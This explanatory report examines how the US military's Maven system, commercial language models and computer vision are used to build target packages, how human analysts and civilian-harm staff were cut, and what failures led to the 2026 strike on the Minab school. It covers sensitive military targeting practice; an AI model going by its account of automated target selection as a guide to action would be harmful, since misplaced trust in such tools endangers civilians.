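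The process for planned air strikes is less smooth than in the demonstrations. As of July 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that air staffs had recently been building their ranked target lists mostly in Excel and PowerPoint, within a 72-hour planning cycle. So even when Maven assembles a package in minutes, someone might still paste it into a spreadsheet as a row. Different headquarters have different versions of the files and struggle to keep them consistent. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that the resulting errors could kill civilians or friendly troops.

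After the strike, the user can watch the drone and satellite feeds on the same screen and request new pictures. A person judges the damage and fills in the damage fields. The pictures will usually show whether the weapon hit the shed, but they are much less likely to show whether the shed was ever a workshop.

CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of rigour. The claim about speed is well supported, but the article's main evidence is about tempo and staff numbers, which don't show whether a faster staff is more careful or less careful.

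### What language models add

Computer vision handles an object's appearance and location, while large language models mostly handle the text associated with it. Maven users access these models through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, mainly to answer questions, summarise, find patterns over time and draft text. The evidence is stronger for some of these uses than for others.

The best documented uses are answering questions and summarising. The Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed describe a tool, Maven Threads, that works on files the user uploads. A targeteer could give it forty reports on the missile force and ask which of them mention the shed. Another tool provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information, and a third lets people who can't program build functions that use a language model. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war,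 official says* reports that the military's transport command has used AI in Maven to summarise the previous 24 hours of aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds, which used to take four or five people hours. The figures come from the official in charge and concern logistics, but summarising reports for a target package is a similar task.

The main source on detecting patterns over time is Sean Batir, who was Maven's technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) until 2025. He told Manson that language models can find regularities in thousands of computer-vision detections. The detections might show, for instance, that a covered lorry visits the shed every second Tuesday night. He also said the models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible responses. Batir knew the system well, but he was describing what the models can do, and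 a model can give a plausible explanation for the lorry's visits even when that explanation is false.

The evidence on drafting is weaker. A BBC story, reprinted by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, reported that officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors, citing an unnamed person who had seen a Palantir demonstration. Palantir's 2023 video shows an analyst asking an assistant for courses of action and then carrying one forward, but it depicts an imaginary scenario and planned features.

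An unnamed NGA official also told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing which steps the official meant.

The strongest evidence that language models were used in targeting comes from a court case about a power plant. In June 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that Maven runs a version of Grok, the model built by Elon Musk's xAI, for work including targeting. He added that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network, the equivalent of up to six million pages. He did not explain what Grok did in combat, as Military Times noted in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026). Token counts normally include what a model reads, so one question about a thousand-page file adds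 a thousand pages to the total. Much of that total may also be unrelated to targeting.

Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, denies that AI picks targets, but the BBC's sources said that staff fed data into language models to identify potential targets. Both can be true if the software proposes candidates and a person chooses among them. That person makes the final decision on each candidate, but the software largely determines which places people consider.

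### Which models Maven uses now

Palantir doesn't make its own AI models, Sankar told CBS News (*Transcript*, 2026), so Maven depends on other companies for them. When the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, the language model in Maven was Anthropic's Claude. By then the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon ordered its staff and contractors to stop using Claude.

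Accounts differ on how quickly they did so. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". The BBC's sources said Claude was still in use in late September, including in operations against Iran, and several said it was running inside Maven. On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

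Michael said Maven's users now have newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT, which they prefer to Claude, and Grok, which they find faster. In *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, Stan (2026) reports that Sankar listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as replacements, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Sankar was talking about the Pentagon as a whole, so it is less certain that the Google and Nvidia models run in Maven. xAI told a federal appeals court on 12 October that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations" in a current conflict, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

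Some coverage of Stanley's declaration went further and credited Grok with helping to hit 2,000 targets in the first four days of the war, which is doubtful. In the sentence about those targets, quoted in Anews' *Pentagon reveals Musk’s Grok AI used in Iran war* (2026), Stanley credited Maven's "frontier workflows" in general. Stanley then called the result a testament to Grok's efficiency, but Manson reported at the time that Claude had that role, and CSIS later wrote that Anthropic had supplied Maven's language models up to then. Stanley was also helping to defend a power plant that xAI needs, and xAI's own brief came from the same dispute.

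According to Sankar, the users who build AI applications also choose the models. Two headquarters could therefore run the same reports through different models and get different summaries of the same shed. Measuring how often Claude drops a caveat would not show how often Grok does. If a package includes machine-written text, later reviewers would benefit from knowing which model and version wrote it.

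### Other armies and other tools

The idea of automating the whole package is older than these models. In August 2019 the US Army asked companies for software to automate several steps, including what it called "target package creation". Tressel (2019), in *Army releases RFI for long-range fires intelligence support*, quoted the Army's complaint that the necessary data was spread across many databases and took so long to collect that it could be obsolete by the time it arrived. Automation was partly meant to fix out-of-date records. It can do that when the data comes from a feed that updates itself, but it only speeds up the delivery of an old description that nobody has revisited.

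NATO acquired Maven in March 2025, as Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) notes. Poland has agreed a five-year deal worth about $300 million, according to Paro and Yirak's podcast notes in *Palantalk*. Its defence minister says that Poland will keep the servers and the keys, though only the buyer and the seller have confirmed this. Paro and Yirak also cite a Guardian report that the German company Helsing has launched a rival targeting platform. Palantir representatives told Rozouvan that European militaries differ in how far they have automated the link between sensors and weapons. Israel's Gospel and Lavender and Ukraine's Delta are separate systems with the same general purpose. As more armies exchange targets through such software, more officers will judge a case from a form that someone in another country filled in.

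### What the form does to the evidence

A standard template lets a commander with 300 candidates sort them by date or find the ones with nothing in the civilian field, which nobody could do quickly with 300 essays. It can also make analysts answer a useful question. If the Belgrade target sheet had included a box for how the CIA officer obtained the coordinates, a reviewer might have stopped the strike.

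The cost is that a form keeps only what it has room for. Suppose an analyst writes this (invented) note about the shed:

> The long shed on the north edge of town was probably a repair workshop for missile launchers as of spring 2017. That comes from one driver who delivered parts there, and we have since lost touch with him. A satellite photo from 2023 shows timber in the yard and no military vehicles. Our imagery analyst thinks the army has left. I'm less sure, because the launchers could be inside.

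In May 2026 a colleague enters the shed on a form whose fields resemble those in Palantir's product sheet:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Profile | Missile launcher repair workshop |
| Location | Coordinates of the centre of the roof |
| Intelligence | 2 items attached (1 report, 1 satellite photo) |
| Last change | 14 May 2026 |
| No-strike list | No match |
| Stage | Sent for approval |

The colleague has not exactly lied, but the word "probably" is gone because the profile records the type of building and not how likely that identification is. The only date on the form is the day somebody typed the entry, so nine-year-old information looks recent. The form had no field for the imagery analyst's disagreement. The worst problem is that the satellite photo, which is the best evidence against the target, now appears as one of two items supporting it as a target.

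At a second workshop, a drone might have filmed a launcher going in last week, and an intercepted call from the repair crew might have confirmed the address. Its form would also have a repair workshop in the profile, two items of intelligence, a recent date and no match on the no-strike list, so anyone comparing the two forms would have no reason to prefer the second.

The military's official folder would keep more of the note, because it has places for confidence ratings, sources and dissent. But its "date of last information" has the same flaw as the invented form, and the ratings don't help a commander if staff leave them out of the short brief. Palantir's software could also hold the whole note. The colleague could have written the doubts into the profile, and anyone can open the attachments, but a person with hundreds of cards to get through will not open many.

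Automation makes such losses more likely, because software handles fixed fields much more easily than hedged prose. It can sort by category, match coordinates against a list or count attachments. A warning about ageing intelligence will work if the software counts from 2017, or even from 2023, but not from 14 May 2026.

Language models could recover some of what the form lost, because they can read the analyst's original note. If a targeteer asked one for every reason to doubt that the shed is still a workshop, it would very likely find the timber. But that depends on someone asking and on the model having the note. If it drafts the commander's one-page brief from the form alone, it will write a fluent paragraph that describes a missile workshop, cites two sources and omits the timber.

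## Which human assessors have been replaced?

The analyst who saw timber in the yard could still object when the one-page brief reached the commander, if someone still had the job of reading such briefs. When people talk about AI replacing such analysts, they can mean three different things.

Under full automation, a machine does a whole task that a person used to do. With thinner staffing, software allows fewer people to do the same task. A dropped task is one that neither people nor machines do any more. These changes lead to different mistakes. If a machine interprets images, someone can at least measure how often it is wrong. A smaller staff may do good work until the number of targets rises. When a command drops a task, there is no result to check, and the errors that the task used to catch go unnoticed.

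### Intelligence that no person has handled

The clearest American example of full automation is at the NGA, the agency that analyses imagery and maps. In June 2025 its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, told a conference that the agency was sending intelligence that no human hands had touched to recipients including commanders, the defense secretary and the president. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported that each of these products has a border labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence).

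The border that Whitworth called a "template" is a disclosure label rather than a form for target packages. Its matrix shows which step a machine carried out, such as interpreting the image or sending out the result. Software fills in the label automatically. Nothing in his description suggests that it has fields for a target's function, the civilians nearby or the reasons for attacking it. The NGA would not release a picture of the label or its full text.

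The matrix also makes "no human hands" harder to interpret. The phrase could describe a machine that only distributes a report an analyst wrote, which automates a clerical job, or one that interprets the image, which takes over an assessor's job. Whitworth described products that were "100 percent machine-generated", so the agency seems to do both, but the proportions aren't public.

Suppose a satellite passes over the shed, a computer vision model counts four lorries in the yard, and software sends Central Command a report with a border labelling it as machine-made. Anyone who sees the border knows that nobody has looked at the picture, and can ask an analyst to do so. The label is less useful once a targeteer copies "four lorries" into the target folder, and there is no public account of whether the label would be copied too.

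The NGA has not published a count of these products, so it is also unclear how far they have spread since 2025. The indirect evidence concerns NGA Maven, the agency's tools for analysing images and video, which are separate from the Maven Smart System that commanders' staffs use. MeriTalk reported over 20,000 active users in 2025. The agency's deputy director, Markham (2026), told Congress that there were over 30,000 by March 2026. He added that automated tools, such as those that detect changes between images, do "about 30 percent of basic analytic work", and that some commands had cut the time to detect objects by as much as 80 percent.

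These figures show that many more people now work with machine help. They are weak evidence of how much intelligence goes out without a person looking at it, since a user who checks a yellow box on a screen is still a human assessor.

The agency's plans for mapping look more like using fewer analysts. In March 2026 it asked companies for software to find and classify buildings, roads and other features in images, as Defence Blog's *U.S. NGA moves to replace manual geospatial analysis with AI* (2026) reported. It wants at least 90 percent accuracy, and 99 percent for some features, with analysts validating and correcting the results. The software must also be able to link buildings into larger facilities, such as military installations. That would save a lot of work, but the software could easily group a shed with the barracks beside it, and they would stay grouped unless an analyst separated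 them.

Some assessment has also moved to companies. Through its Luno programme, worth $500 million according to ExecutiveGov, the NGA buys finished analysis rather than raw images. A person may still do that analysis, but they work for a company instead of the government.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known evidence for smaller targeting staffs comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). Probasco wrote that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven and with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, had matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

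The claim is based on Scarlet Dragon, the series of exercises in which the corps developed its version of Maven. Probasco's team at Georgetown University interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise in June 2023. The paper has no footnote for the comparison and doesn't give the number of targets, the time spent on each or the error rate for either cell. When Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco repeated the claim in July 2026, they dated the achievement to 2022 but cited only the earlier paper.

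"Performance" probably meant speed, since the corps's commander judged the developers by the efficiency of targeting. General John Cogbill, another senior officer in the corps, told a conference that Scarlet Dragon began as a way to use AI to find potential targets and pass them digitally to a shooter (MeriTalk, 2024). No one has published how often the 20 people chose the wrong object, and it's unclear whether anyone counted.

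The figure of 2,000 is even more doubtful. Orban's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, a wartime article for the Air Force, described the 2003 cell as a "25-person team". The larger number is very close to the number of staff in the entire air operations centre where the cell worked. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an official U.S. Air Force collection of figures from the campaign, puts that staff at 1,966 on 21 March 2003, up from 672 before the war. The most likely explanation seems to be that the 2,000 refers to the whole centre, but this is only an inference because Probasco doesn't name a source.

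The comparison, if it is right, is between a targeting cell and a headquarters that ran a whole air war. The centre's staff planned routes for hundreds of aircraft and worked out how to overcome Iraqi air defences, according to a wartime report by the U.S. Air Force. The campaign involved 41,404 flights in 30 days, including those by tankers and transports. Most of the centre's staff were not assessing urgent targets.

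Comparing 20 with 25 would be unfair in the other direction, because the 25 relied on planners and intelligence staff elsewhere in the centre. But the corps's 20 also had help from at least 21 companies that worked on the software and whose engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises. A fair comparison would count supporting staff on both sides or on neither.

Two other estimates of the saving are more modest than 99 percent, and easier to believe. Joe O'Callaghan, the now retired colonel who led the corps's work on Maven, has said that it let a staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the people, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet summarising an investigation by *The Economist*. A senior targeting officer cited in Wikipedia's *Project Maven* estimated that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with the software and 30 without it, so the same number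 of decisions would take a little over a third of the time. Both men were giving impressions of a system they knew well, and neither figure measures accuracy.

Even with better numbers, an exercise would be a poor guide to a war. The corps fired live rounds at practice targets. Someone presumably knew what each target was, and no civilians lived nearby. *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003) describes how the cell had to estimate the risk to civilians before each strike in 2003. Many of the cell's targets were leaders who were trying to hide. Scarlet Dragon also began with finding targets in fresh images, so it tested dynamic targeting and offers very little evidence of how 20 people would deal with a list of old records like the shed's.

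Later accounts soon left out these qualifications. Early in the war with Iran, Tech Brew wrote that the 2003 invasion had needed "2,000 intelligence analysts" and that AI was apparently reducing this to about 20 people in Iran. No public evidence supports the figure of 20. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss how Maven had performed in the war.

The workloads were also very different. The Air Force counted 156 missions against urgent targets in 2003 and another 686 against mobile or otherwise important ones, or about 28 a day in total. In Iran, US forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and later settled at 300 to 500 a day. Most of those strikes were presumably planned in advance, but somebody still had to assess the targets, and a cell the size of the one in 2003 would have been far too small.

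The example shows that a small staff with good software can move targets from image to gun very quickly, but basing staffing levels on it would be a mistake. A 2026 British study of digital targeting, covered by UK Defence Journal, cautions against prioritizing measures such as a set number of targets in a set time.

### The teams that nobody replaced

The military has dropped most of the work done by its civilian harm teams. These staff mapped where civilians lived and worked near possible targets, proposed ways to avoid hurting them, and helped assess the harm after attacks. About 200 people once did this work across the Pentagon, including roughly 30 at a dedicated centre. Former staff told ProPublica that the administration had eliminated around 90 percent of the mission, Straight Arrow News reported in July 2026. Most commands were left with no more than one adviser, and Central Command's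 team went from ten people to one.

Officials later refilled a few of the eliminated posts to help with the Iran campaign. The report doesn't specify how many of these posts were at Central Command, or whether they went to the same people or to newcomers, who would have had to learn the region during a war.

The cuts came before the strike on the school in Minab, though that alone doesn't show that a full team would have prevented it.

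No public account describes software that took over the teams' work, though some of that work could probably be automated. A language model could search reports for clinics and markets near an aimpoint, for example, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite earlier research on using AI to reduce civilian harm. But someone would still have to ask for the search, judge the results and take them to the planners. At 300 targets a day, one adviser working a twelve-hour shift would have less than two and a half minutes for each.

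Certified staff still estimate collateral damage before a strike, so the civilian harm teams' task arguably survives elsewhere. But those staff assume the file describes the target correctly, and the teams had a wider job, which included learning from past strikes. A command that stops studying those strikes will find it harder to notice when it repeats a mistake.

### What an experienced assessor adds

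Computer vision models learn to identify objects from images that people have labeled. At the Council on Foreign Relations event *Transforming Terrain*, Whitworth said that some NGA analysts had been identifying objects for thirty or forty years, and that the agency wanted its models to benefit from that experience by having the analysts label images. A label records the analyst's answer, such as "missile launcher", but usually leaves out how the analyst knew and what else the object could have been.

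Local knowledge is part of what is missing. The American diplomats who had visited the new Chinese embassy in Belgrade had it. An analyst might also know that furniture makers in the shed's province often rent old army buildings. The NGA has kept staff close to where this knowledge matters. Whitworth said the average regional or other major command had between 80 and 100 of them, who could help the commander without asking headquarters for permission. These staff also hear things in conversation that nobody enters in a database.

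Human assessors also doubt their own conclusions, and a model's confidence score is a weak substitute for that doubt. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that image classifiers can give a wrong answer with high confidence, and that commanders generally lack tools for detecting such failures automatically. A good analyst can explain a doubt and suggest which new photograph would settle it. People can also doubt the tool itself. Soldiers in the XVIII Airborne Corps noticed that an algorithm did worse when the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators sometimes switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy drop.

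An assessor's doubts help only if the assessor can slow the process down. In the 2003 air operations centre, British officers led some shifts of the cell that dealt with urgent targets. John Fyfe, an American lieutenant colonel who studied the cell, found that they reconsidered the risks more methodically than their American colleagues, and that their shifts had no friendly fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. The officers' caution may have helped, but it may not have been the main reason, because the British also worked under stricter rules.

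Their government had to approve every strike that used British aircraft or bases, which probably helped as well. The UK Ministry of Defence (2003) recorded that it had influenced specific American target plans "on a number of occasions". The intelligence officer who doubted the Belgrade target had no comparable authority. A command could let software block some packages, such as any whose newest image is more than a year old. But someone has to think of each rule in advance, whereas a person with the right to object can do so for reasons nobody expected.

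Experienced staff also remember old arguments. Suppose the NGA and the DIA disagreed about the shed in 2019 and the commander took it off the list. If the database only records that someone removed it, a new targeteer may well propose it again. An analyst who took part in the dispute would recognise the address. A language model might find the old emails, if the agencies kept them and gave it access. The NGA is fairly well placed to retain this memory, since only about 3 percent of its staff are military and civilians can stay in one field for decades. Agencies can still lose it unintentionally through reorganisations and early retirements.

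### A skill that was already scarce

The shortage of skilled targeteers is older than Maven. In an article for the Air Force's university, Major Chance Smith, who helps run an intelligence squadron in Hawaii, describes a long neglect of targeting intelligence at the national level. Smith writes that many of the same institutional problems persist three decades later, despite repeated lessons from combat. Even during the 2003 campaign, only about 43 percent of the air operations centre's staff had formal training for working in one.

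AI therefore can't be blamed for the decline, although it may make the decline easier to ignore. A headquarters short of targeteers has an obvious reason to buy software, and once the software is producing folders, filling the empty posts seems less urgent. But someone who has never built a folder by hand will find it harder to notice what is missing from one a machine filled in, and even trained reviewers can defer to a machine too readily.

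Analysts also learn the trade by doing routine work. If tools do 30 percent of the basic analysis, junior analysts get less practice at the tasks their seniors trained on. An agency could make up for this with exercises, or by having juniors label images and check the models' output, but it would have to plan and pay for training that used to happen on the job.

The Army's targeting centre at Fort Sill has proposed adding human staff instead of replacing them. In his 2026 articles, Sorrell writes that gaps persist in the Army's capacity for target development, and calls for permanent "target production cells" at its regional headquarters. Of the 24 proposed staff, three would manage the process, ten would do the earlier work of identifying and describing targets, and eleven would handle weapons, aimpoints and collateral damage. Ten of those eleven would be certified analysts.

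In the plan, junior analysts would learn by helping to manage target lists and check quality under experienced colleagues. Sorrell warns that even a well-designed cell can lose its skills without recurring training. His cell would have 24 posts for a single headquarters, all assigned to people, compared with the 20 people in Scarlet Dragon. It would write full folders to the joint standards, which is slower work than passing a fresh detection to a gun.

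So far this is only a proposal. Army and joint doctrine don't define such cells, and Sorrell lists limited budgets and dependence on certified staff among the constraints.

### The case that machines free people for harder work

Officials argue that automation gives analysts more time for judgement. NGA's page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims that machines "liberate analysts" for critical projects and assessments, and that machines and analysts should each do what they do best. Markham told Congress that automated tools free users for more complex problems. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect a similar benefit in air strike planning, where staff currently have to collect much of their information from individual units.

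In many cases the software isn't replacing anybody, because without computer vision people would never look at most of the images the NGA takes in. Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp (2026), who succeeded Whitworth as director, told Congress in April that the volume of data the agency takes in would more than triple by fiscal year 2032. Whitworth said the objects his analysts look for can take up two hundred-thousandths of a percent of an image. The software may find a launcher that no human would have had time to search for.

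But the agency's figures also suggest that any relief could be short-lived. If the basic work triples along with the data and machines still do 30 percent of it, analysts will have three times as much basic work as they do now. Machines would need to do more than three-quarters of the tripled work to keep the analysts' load at today's level. They may well reach that share, given how fast they are improving. Until then, analysts will spend much of the time machines save them on the additional work.

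Whether analysts spend any spare time on harder questions also depends on leaders' staffing decisions. Bredenkamp described analysts as the agency's "asymmetric advantage" and said it was hiring and retraining people to work with AI. Total staff numbers, which Whitworth put at about 16,000 and Markham at over 15,000, don't show whether analysts have moved to harder work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that capable software may lead commanders to underestimate how many people and how much time careful judgement still requires. At Central Command, nine of the ten people whose job was to think about civilians had left before the war, but not because machines had freed them for harder work.

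In March 2026 the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, wrote that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That promise concerns the last decision, so it would still hold if nobody except the commander had looked at the package.

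## What went wrong in the strike on the Minab school?

People also made the final decision in the attack that destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Admiral Cooper's command carried out the strike, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

The Pentagon has investigated the strike but hasn't published its findings, so much of the public account comes from unnamed officials. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation from September, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Its sources, including officials who worked on the Pentagon's inquiry, described a build-up of small failures, any of which someone could have caught.

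### A naval compound that became a school

In 2013 the site was part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), an Iranian force separate from the regular military. An American record that called it a naval facility would have been correct at the time. Straight Arrow News reported that by 2016 satellite pictures showed a fence between the school and the base, and a separate entrance. According to Bloomberg's investigation, the walls and entrances were completed in 2017. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

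Routine upkeep of the military's target database, MIDB, was the first check that should have caught the change. Nobody corrected the record, so the site kept its old label. The school was in Iranian business listings, which Reuters searched after the strike, so finding it would not have taken secret intelligence.

One analyst did notice the changes and noted them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to MIDB, and the note never reached commanders. The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. According to the Los Angeles Times, at least two of the systems analysts use to comment on images have historically had no connection to the official database. A comment in a separate tool apparently didn't trigger the change request needed to correct a MIDB record.

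Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database. The public accounts don't identify the reviewers or describe their instructions. If their job was to confirm that the building was still standing, for example, they could have done it properly without asking who was inside.

The age of the pictures doesn't fully explain the mistake either. The Times reported that targeting staff were using images that nobody had updated for seven years, which would date them to about 2019, after the walls had gone up and the play markings had appeared. Unless the images were poor, anyone who looked carefully could have seen that the site no longer looked like a naval facility. Staff may have trusted the written description and used the picture mainly to locate the roof.

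### From the database to the missiles

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air attack. Central Command's staff had to find strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the IRGC's navy was a high priority. The school site went into Maven with its old label, along with other potential targets, and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. The officials' account doesn't make clear whether the software or a person made that recommendation. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare target lists and assess how each target served the operation, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes.

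One of several remaining checks was a set of warnings in the databases. In July CNN reported that the Pentagon's targeting systems had flagged some of the Iranian records as out of date and in need of review. Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that senior commanders approved some of the strikes anyway. Two of the three said the commanders did so for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

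If this report is right, it describes the most serious failure of all, because the check worked and people overrode it. The military's own standards call for taking targets with expired intelligence off the list until staff have rechecked them. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report. Straight Arrow News, which summarised it, wrote that the commanders had disregarded warnings about this site. The quoted details refer only to "some" records, but the overridden warnings could hardly have led to the strike unless one of them applied to the school.

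Vetting by outside agencies was another chance to catch the mistake. Central Command vetted targets before the war, the Los Angeles Times reported, but nobody has established publicly whether the Minab site was among them. Either the agencies never received the folder, which current doctrine allows, or they received it and missed the school. The second possibility would be more worrying, because the one check that used independent evidence would also have failed.

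Former military officials told Semafor that reviewers would normally also have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). A reviewer who spotted something odd could have asked for a computer vision comparison of old and new images, but the officials didn't know whether anyone had. Without that comparison, they said, a reviewer working from outdated information would have had little reason for doubt.

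No member of a civilian harm team reviewed the site. The staff cuts were partly to blame, but the inquiry officials also pointed to a decision to keep the team out of planning and operations. Central Command's one remaining adviser might therefore not have seen the target even if there had been time. The review was never mandatory, although it had become routine in recent years. The officials were unsure whether it would have raised questions about Minab. It was probably more likely to do so than most of the other checks, because anyone mapping the civilians around the site would have had reason to look for schools.

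Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a report that Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The military fired two Tomahawk cruise missiles, which have no crew, so nobody on board could notice the mistake. The missiles hit the building they were aimed at. Classes were in session because Saturday is a normal school day in Iran.

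After the first explosion, a preschool teacher nearby told her pupils to get under their desks, and a second explosion quickly followed. Drop Site News gathered her account and those of parents and rescuers, which its reporter Jeremy Scahill described in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* mentions a possible third hit, but Bloomberg's sources counted two missiles.

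### How many people died

The prosecutor in Minab gave the most detailed count, announcing a final toll of 156 in early April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that he listed 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. The pupils on his list were 73 boys and 47 girls, although many news reports call Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school.

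Other figures are higher. Iranian authorities gave the New York Times a toll of at least 175 in March, and *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026), an early article for The Intercept, gives the same number. Iranian state media used the number 168. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives this as the total, but Straight Arrow News gives it as the number of children alone. One of the two outlets has probably confused the total with the number of children. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), a newsletter, cites a count by independent investigators but doesn't name them.

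| Who gave the figure | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Investigators cited by Shalev | 157 | 123 |
| Bloomberg, in September | more than 150 | at least 123 |
| Iranian state media, in Gulf News | 168 | most of the dead |
| Iranian authorities, to the New York Times | at least 175 | not given |
| Iranian state media, in Straight Arrow News | at least 182 | at least 168 |

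Most later counts fall between 150 and 160, and only the prosecutor's gives a full breakdown, so a figure in that range seems most likely. But the prosecutor is an official of a government at war with the United States, and Gulf News noted in September that there had been no final accounting.

### Old records, trusted software and haste

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, blamed humans for the strike, whereas many critics had blamed AI in the days after it. The sources said that the people who gather intelligence and maintain the target lists had missed the changes at the site or had failed to enter them in the database. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more images and documents than people can, and even a simple internet search could have turned up the school. A week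 earlier, officials had told the New York Times something similar. They called the strike "human error in wartime" and thought new technology was unlikely to have caused it (quoted in Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

This explains well how the record came to be wrong. The school opened years before language models were useful to the military, and people were responsible for correcting MIDB. The site was also a fixed target, selected in advance, whereas the military's AI was mostly designed to find moving or unknown targets.

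Albergotti's argument is less convincing about the last few days. Maven already gave staff a language model that could search and summarise documents, and the school still stayed on the list, so the claim that AI might have caught the error depends on a use of AI that apparently nobody tried. An automated comparison with public maps or business listings could well have worked, but somebody would have had to connect those sources to a classified system and decide who must respond to a mismatch. Albergotti also calls the changes in the satellite images "subtle", which is hard to reconcile with a wall, a football pitch and a painted playground.

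Officials who had worked on the Pentagon's inquiry gave a different account in September. They said some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven. These staff expected the software to flag old information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target. It isn't clear why, but one possible reason is that Palantir's 2023 product sheet for its target-management software advertises warnings about ageing intelligence. Someone who had seen such a warning on other targets could easily assume that a record without one was current.

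This would be a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it deserves. It would be unusual because the staff may have been relying on a check that the software never made. The account explains why people who might otherwise have questioned the target let it through, but not why the record was wrong or why commanders would have gone ahead after receiving warnings.

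A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data, but added that people who use such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract.

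Palantir may well be right about the contract. But data can still go unchecked if the contract makes the government responsible for checking it and the government's staff believe the software does it. Since the strike, the company has added a function that looks for reasons to disqualify a target. This suggests such a check was technically possible, though not that Palantir had promised one.

Haste also contributed. The inquiry officials said the order to attack on such a scale left less time to finalise targets. Haste would explain why several safeguards failed at once, including the warnings overridden for "expediency". The software probably contributed to the haste even if it worked as intended, because without Maven the staff might have had to choose fewer targets or start later. But reviewers who had plenty of time had also missed the school for years.

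These explanations are mostly compatible. People left a false record in the database, and haste and misplaced trust in the software then removed the last chances to correct it. The main disagreement is about how much difference Maven made. On that point, the officials from the inquiry deserve more weight than Albergotti's sources, who spoke in March, before the investigators had submitted their findings. But the inquiry officials were also anonymous, and some in the military may prefer to blame overreliance on software rather than decisions by senior commanders.

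Klare's article shows that the matter was unsettled in the spring. It says Central Command found in a preliminary assessment that the school had been put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but it also describes AI's role in the strike as unclear.

The best evidence would be Maven's records for this target, if the Pentagon kept them. They could show what a targeteer saw on screen in late February. If a warning appeared and someone dismissed it, the fault was mainly human. If MIDB had flagged the record but the flag was lost when the data moved into Maven, Palantir, or whoever configured the connection, would share the blame. It would also help to know whether the commanders in CNN's report received a warning about this record or only a caution that many Iranian records were old.

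Investigators could also take a sample of Iranian sites from the same database and compare how often errors got through when staff prepared the targets in Maven and when they used older methods. If the rates were similar, Maven probably made little difference to accuracy. To assess Palantir's responsibility, investigators could examine the contract and the training materials, which would show what the company had promised and what staff had learned to expect.

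### The duty to verify a target

A strike that kills civilians by mistake is not always illegal under the law of war, but Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Lawfare explains that the rule is also part of customary law, which binds the country anyway. Human Rights Watch adds that an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military.

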